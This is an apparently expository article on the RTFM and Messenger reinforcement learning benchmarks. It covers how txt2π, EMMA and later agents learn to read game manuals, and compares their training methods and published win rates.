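The model has to learn all of this from wins and losses. Zhong and colleagues trained txt2π with IMPALA, a method that divides the work between many copies of the game. They used the version in *TorchBeast*, free software from FAIR that Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) wrote for this kind of experiment.

Twenty actors play separate games and send stretches of up to 80 frames to a single learner, which updates the network in batches of 24 stretches. If a game turns out better than the value estimate, the learner makes the actions that led there more likely, and if it turns out worse, less likely. By the time a batch arrives, the learner may have changed the policy that produced it. IMPALA corrects for this by weighting each action by how likely it is under the current policy compared with the older one.

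During training, Zhong and colleagues also subtracted 0.02 from the reward at every step and used a discount factor of 0.99, both of which favour quick wins. An agent that evades the monsters until the limit of 1,000 frames accumulates discounted penalties of about −2, which is worse than losing immediately. A small bonus for spreading out its action probabilities encouraged the agent to keep exploring. They chose the settings for each model using only the training games, and trained every configuration five times to see how much the results varied.

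## How well RTFM agents did, and what later researchers found

Zhong and colleagues first tested txt2π on the easiest version of RTFM, with a 6×6 grid, stationary monsters, simplified sentences and no groups to tell apart. They compared it with a plain convolutional network, which received a summary of the texts alongside the grid, and with a network of ordinary FiLM layers. They also removed three parts of txt2π, one at a time. The table gives average win rates over five training runs, with standard deviations.

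| Model | Training dynamics, 6×6 | Unseen dynamics, 6×6 | Unseen dynamics, 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 24 ± 0% | 25 ± 1% | 13 ± 1% |
| FiLM | 49 ± 1% | 49 ± 2% | 32 ± 3% |
| txt2π without attention guided by the goal | 49 ± 2% | 49 ± 2% | 35 ± 6% |
| txt2π without attention guided by the grid | 49 ± 2% | 49 ± 1% | 40 ± 12% |
| txt2π without the grid modulating the text | 49 ± 1% | 49 ± 2% | 35 ± 2% |
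| txt2π | 84 ± 21% | 83 ± 21% | 66 ± 22% |

On the 6×6 grid, txt2π did as well with unseen rules as with the rules it had trained on, so it must have learned to use the document. The convolutional network won about a quarter of its games, no better than pure guessing. FiLM and the three reduced models won about half. Zhong and colleagues watched the reduced models play and saw them often pick up a random item and then attack the correct monster.

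The full model's results varied widely between runs. A single stuck run could explain the spread, since four runs at 92% and one at 49% would average 83% with a standard deviation of 19 points, close to the reported figures. A later paper by three of the same researchers supports this explanation. In *Improving Policy Learning via Language Dynamics Distillation*, Zhong, Mu and colleagues (2022) note that win rates on RTFM rise in steps, because an agent that has learned only some of the cross-references gets stuck at an intermediate level.

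Zhong and colleagues found the same ranking of models in a second game, based on rock-paper-scissors. Each time, the document gives a new cycle with new letters, such as a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If the agent meets a "b goblin", it has to fetch the "a" item before fighting it. The goal never changes, so the agent needs only one lookup. All the models handled cycles they had not seen. With new letters, models with earlier training learned the new games much faster than models starting from scratch.

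### The curriculum and the full game

Training txt2π directly on the full game failed, so Zhong and colleagues started with the simplest version and added the difficulties one by one, carrying the same five networks from stage to stage. These win rates are for the training dynamics on the 6×6 grid:

| Version | From scratch | After the earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 84 ± 20% | – |
| With moving monsters | 26 ± 7% | 85 ± 9% |
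| With several monsters per team and modifiers per element as well | 23 ± 2% | 77 ± 10% |
| With human-written templates as well (full game) | 23 ± 2% | 65 ± 17% |

The comparison is not quite even, because the curriculum took 250 million frames in total and the runs from scratch took 100 million. But the intermediate stages seem to have helped, since agents that went straight from the simplest version to the full game reached only 40%.

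With unseen dynamics, the win rate on the full 6×6 game fell from 65% to 55 ± 22%. Agents trained further on the 10×10 grid won 61% of games there with training dynamics and 43 ± 13% with unseen ones. Oddly, agents trained only on the 6×6 grid did better on the 10×10 grid with unseen dynamics, winning 55 ± 27%, though with five runs and such large spreads the difference may be chance. On the simplest version of the game, the win rate barely dropped between training and unseen dynamics, so txt2π generalised less well as the game became harder.

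The agents won 55% of games, more than twice what guessing would achieve, which shows that they used the text. But they still lost nearly half the time in a game that people could solve consistently, so Zhong and colleagues are too generous when they write in their abstract that the curriculum produces policies that "excel" on complex RTFM tasks. They are more cautious in their conclusion, where they write that the best models trail human players.

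Zhong and colleagues also examined txt2π's attention. The attention guided by the goal consistently focused on the clause about the target team. In later layers, attention concentrated around the names of monsters and modifiers, particularly those on the grid. This is roughly the order in which a player needs to look things up. Agents that won about 80% of their games reliably fetched the right weapon and avoided the wrong monster, while those that won about 50% sometimes took the wrong weapon or kept running from the monsters until time ran out.

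### Messenger: taking away the matching words

The main criticism of RTFM came from a paper by Hanjie and colleagues, including Zhong himself. They argued that RTFM's matching words and small set of templates spare the agent much of the work of grounding. RTFM also shows the agent all possible combinations of entities during training, which may make it easier to work out which word refers to which entity.

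They built a game called Messenger to remove this help. The agent has to collect a message and deliver it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. A manual explains which entity plays which role, but the grid shows only arbitrary symbols, so the agent isn't told which symbol is, for example, the mage. Online workers wrote more than 5,000 descriptions, using several names for each entity, such as "airliner" or "flying machine" for a plane. Some entities always appear together during training, so the agent can tell them apart only by touching them and seeing what happens.

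Messenger has three stages. In the first, three stationary entities are two steps from the agent, which has to touch the right one. In the second, entities can move, and the agent has to get the message and take it to the goal. The third adds enemies that look identical to the message carrier and the goal, so the agent can tell them apart only by how they move.

Messenger's test is also stricter than RTFM's, in which a new combination may include a monster and team that the agent saw paired in training. In Messenger, an entity that is the goal or the message in a test game never had that role in training, so an agent that relies on the roles it learned in training will be misled.

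| Model | Stage 1, training | Stage 1, test | Stage 2, test | Stage 3, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| txt2π, adapted | 98% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| EMMA | 88% | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| Model told which description belongs to which entity | 97% | 97% | 87% | 80% |

txt2π won 2.5% of the test games, while an agent moving at random won 7.8% of first-stage training games. This suggests that txt2π had memorised roles that were wrong in the test games.

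EMMA, the model Hanjie and colleagues designed for Messenger, makes such memorising difficult. It replaces each entity on the grid with a vector made from the manual:

x_e = Σ γ_i v_i, with γ_i = softmax(q_e · k_i / √d)

Here q_e is a learned vector for the entity's symbol, and k_i and v_i are vectors computed from description i, all of length d. The model compares q_e with each k_i to find the description that matches the entity, then uses that description's v_i to represent the entity. If the description says that the mage is the enemy, the rest of the network receives a vector for something like "enemy" instead of the mage's symbol, so it can apply what it has learned about enemies in general.

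The comparison with txt2π was not entirely even. Messenger has no separate goal text, so Hanjie and colleagues replaced txt2π's goal-guided attention with attention within the manual. They also added a memory, because the agent cannot always tell the next step from the current grid. The adapted txt2π received the manual as one long string, while EMMA received each description separately and encoded it with a BERT model whose weights were frozen during training. Hanjie and colleagues considered the pre-trained model essential for handling so many names, but it was not enough by itself, since a BERT model that read both the manual and a written version of the grid barely learned the first stage.

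The results show that success on RTFM did not carry over to a game without matching words. Hanjie and colleagues acknowledge that Messenger requires much simpler reasoning than RTFM, so the results do not mean that RTFM is easy. EMMA was also far from grounding descriptions of movement. It won 10% of games on the third stage, while the model given the correct match between descriptions and entities won 80%.

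### One model for several games

In the *SILG* benchmark, Zhong and colleagues tested whether such techniques worked outside the games they were invented for. They built a shared model around txt2π's FiLM² layers and trained it separately on RTFM, Messenger, a version of NetHack, a text-based household simulation and a street-navigation task.

On the first stage of RTFM, the shared model won 88.8 ± 22.4% of test games. Adding an LSTM, which carried information from one step to the next, raised this to 99.2 ± 0.7%. The much smaller spread means that all five runs with the LSTM learned the game. The improvement is surprising because the current grid, texts and inventory contain everything an RTFM player needs. Zhong and colleagues suggest that memory helps the agent avoid getting stuck in repetitive actions. This stage had stationary monsters and simple sentences, so the result does not show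 that the model could play the full game.

Adding a frozen BERT did not help on RTFM. Zhong and colleagues suspected that a general-purpose language model was of little use in a fantasy world of shamans and goblins. RTFM's rules, such as which adjective beats which element, are also invented, so a model could not learn them from general text. BERT did help on Messenger, where one thing has many names, but the shared model with every addition still won only 31% of first-stage test games, compared with EMMA's 85%.

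Apart from memory, most additions brought no significant gain outside the environment they came from. Replacing entities with text, as EMMA does, worsened the shared model's learning in most other environments because the method fails when the text does not fully describe an entity. Neither txt2π nor EMMA had provided a general method for reading text.

### Learning without a curriculum

The curriculum also required someone to build easier versions of the game, which would be difficult for a task outside a simulator. Other researchers looked for ways to train agents with less help or less experience.

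Zhong, Mu and colleagues, who included Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, separated learning what the text means from learning to win. Their method, Language Dynamics Distillation, first trains a network to predict the next observation in recorded games, without being told which actions the player took. A copy of this network then serves as a fixed teacher while the agent learns by reward. The agent minimises

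J = −J_π + α_V J_V + α_d |f̃(s) − f(s)|

J_π is the expected return, J_V is the error in the agent's value estimates, and the α terms are weights. The last term penalises the agent when its internal representation of a state, f(s), drifts from the teacher's, f̃(s). This keeps the agent from forgetting how the text relates to events in the game.

The method learned better policies than reinforcement learning from scratch on all five SILG tasks, including the first stage of RTFM and the second stage of Messenger. For NetHack, the researchers could use 100,000 screen recordings of human games, but for RTFM they took 10,000 games from an agent that had already mastered the task. Using an expert's games is a reasonable way to test the idea, but it does not help someone who has no expert.

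Dainese and colleagues took a different approach with Reader, which learns a model of the game and plans with it. One network learns how the grid may change after each action and represents the monsters' random moves with a pair of codes. Another, adapted from txt2π, reads the goal and manual and predicts whether a fight will end in a win or a loss. Before each move, Reader simulates 400 continuations and chooses the most promising action.

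They trained it on about a million frames of recorded games, half of them played at random and half by a planner with access to the real game. The table compares average win rates in eight versions with moving monsters, without a curriculum. The last column is for a planner that used the real game instead of a learned model.

| Monsters | Sentences | Order | txt2π, 1 million frames | txt2π, 100 million frames | Reader, 1 million frames | Planner with the real game |
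|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Simple | Fixed | 38% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| One | Simple | Shuffled | 41% | 68% | 85% | 97% |
| One | Natural | Fixed | 39% | 50% | 79% | 97% |
| One | Natural | Shuffled | 42% | 50% | 63% | 97% |
| Two | Simple | Fixed | 9% | 24% | 50% | 83% |
| Two | Simple | Shuffled | 9% | 24% | 47% | 83% |
| Two | Natural | Fixed | 7% | 24% | 24% | 83% |
| Two | Natural | Shuffled | 8% | 24% | 24% | 83% |

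Many of the results are again close to 50% or 25%, the levels that partial or complete guessing would produce. Reader exceeded these levels in more versions than txt2π did, using a hundredth of the experience. But in the two hardest versions, it did no better than guessing.

Planning did not replace the curriculum either. In the original experiments, txt2π reached 85% with two moving monsters and simple sentences after 150 million frames, and 65% with natural sentences after 200 million. Those figures are for training dynamics, but they are well above Reader's 50% and 24%. Dainese and colleagues did not combine Reader with a curriculum or test it on the full game.

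*Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) appears to report the highest published win rates on the full game. Its agent has a manager that reads the texts and chooses a target, and a worker that walks to the target without seeing the texts. The manager first chooses the monster to defeat and then the weapon that defeats it, but the worker goes to the weapon before the monster.

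| Agent | Full game, 6×6 | Full game, 10×10 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager that chooses the weapon first | 43% | 47% |
| Manager that chooses the monster first | 84.2% | 95.7% |
| Worker given the correct targets | about 86% | about 96% |

The order matters because choosing the right weapon requires knowing which monster it is for. A manager that names the weapon first must do all the reasoning in one step. The manager that worked backwards was nearly perfect, and most of its remaining losses came from monsters trapping the agent in a corner, which happened more often on the small grid. Some of txt2π's losses on the full game therefore probably came from failing to escape monsters rather than from misreading the text.

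These results are not directly comparable with txt2π's. Wang and colleagues gave their agent a list of all the objects and their positions. They collected 100,000 games in which a randomly moving agent happened to visit the right weapon and then the right monster, and trained the manager on 80,000 of them. The manager thus learned from correct answers, while txt2π learned only from wins and losses. They also built in the knowledge that every solution consists of two targets. They present the method as needing no modified versions of the game, but they weakened the target monsters while training the worker.

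Even so, the experiment helps to show where the difficulty lies. A fairly small network could learn to read RTFM's documents almost perfectly from examples of correct choices, but learning the same skill from a single reward at the end of each game was much harder.

On Messenger, the same approach won 93% of second-stage test games, compared with EMMA's 85%, but only 13% at the third stage. The manager makes its choices before anything has moved, so it cannot tell identical entities apart. Wang and colleagues argued that the third stage is not a suitable test of reading because the manual alone does not contain the answer. Hanjie and colleagues, however, wanted to test whether an agent could connect a description with what it observes.

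### Two agents, new words and later work

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Entity Divider with Language Grounding in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made a version of RTFM in which two agents have to defeat two monsters and avoid a third. Separate copies of txt2π won 99% of games at the first of five stages, which had no distractors, but 11% at the second and 2% at the last. Their own model, EnDi, which builds on txt2π, won 63% at the last stage. In EnDi, each agent decides which entities to deal with itself, ignores the other entities when choosing its actions, and learns to predict what its partner will do.

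Ding and colleagues also replaced all the monsters and modifiers with new ones, such as "gremlin" and "esoteric", which the original paper had not tried. EnDi still won 56% of games, compared with 61% when only the rules were new. Since it could not have learned what the new words refer to, it presumably won by finding the same words in the document and on the grid. This skill is useful and lets the agent handle an unlimited number of names, but the result also supports the criticism that RTFM agents can succeed by matching words.

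Researchers continued to use both games as benchmarks. *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks* (2023) still treats txt2π and EMMA as the leading models on their respective games. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) uses Messenger to test an agent that, like Reader, learns a model of its world.

Dainese moved from learning such models to having a language model write them. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and Merler (2024) give the language model a description of an environment and have it write a Python program that simulates it. They correct the program using tests and recorded play, then use it to plan. They built a benchmark of 18 RL environments for this purpose. Because the language model can already read, the system no longer has to learn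 to read from wins and losses.
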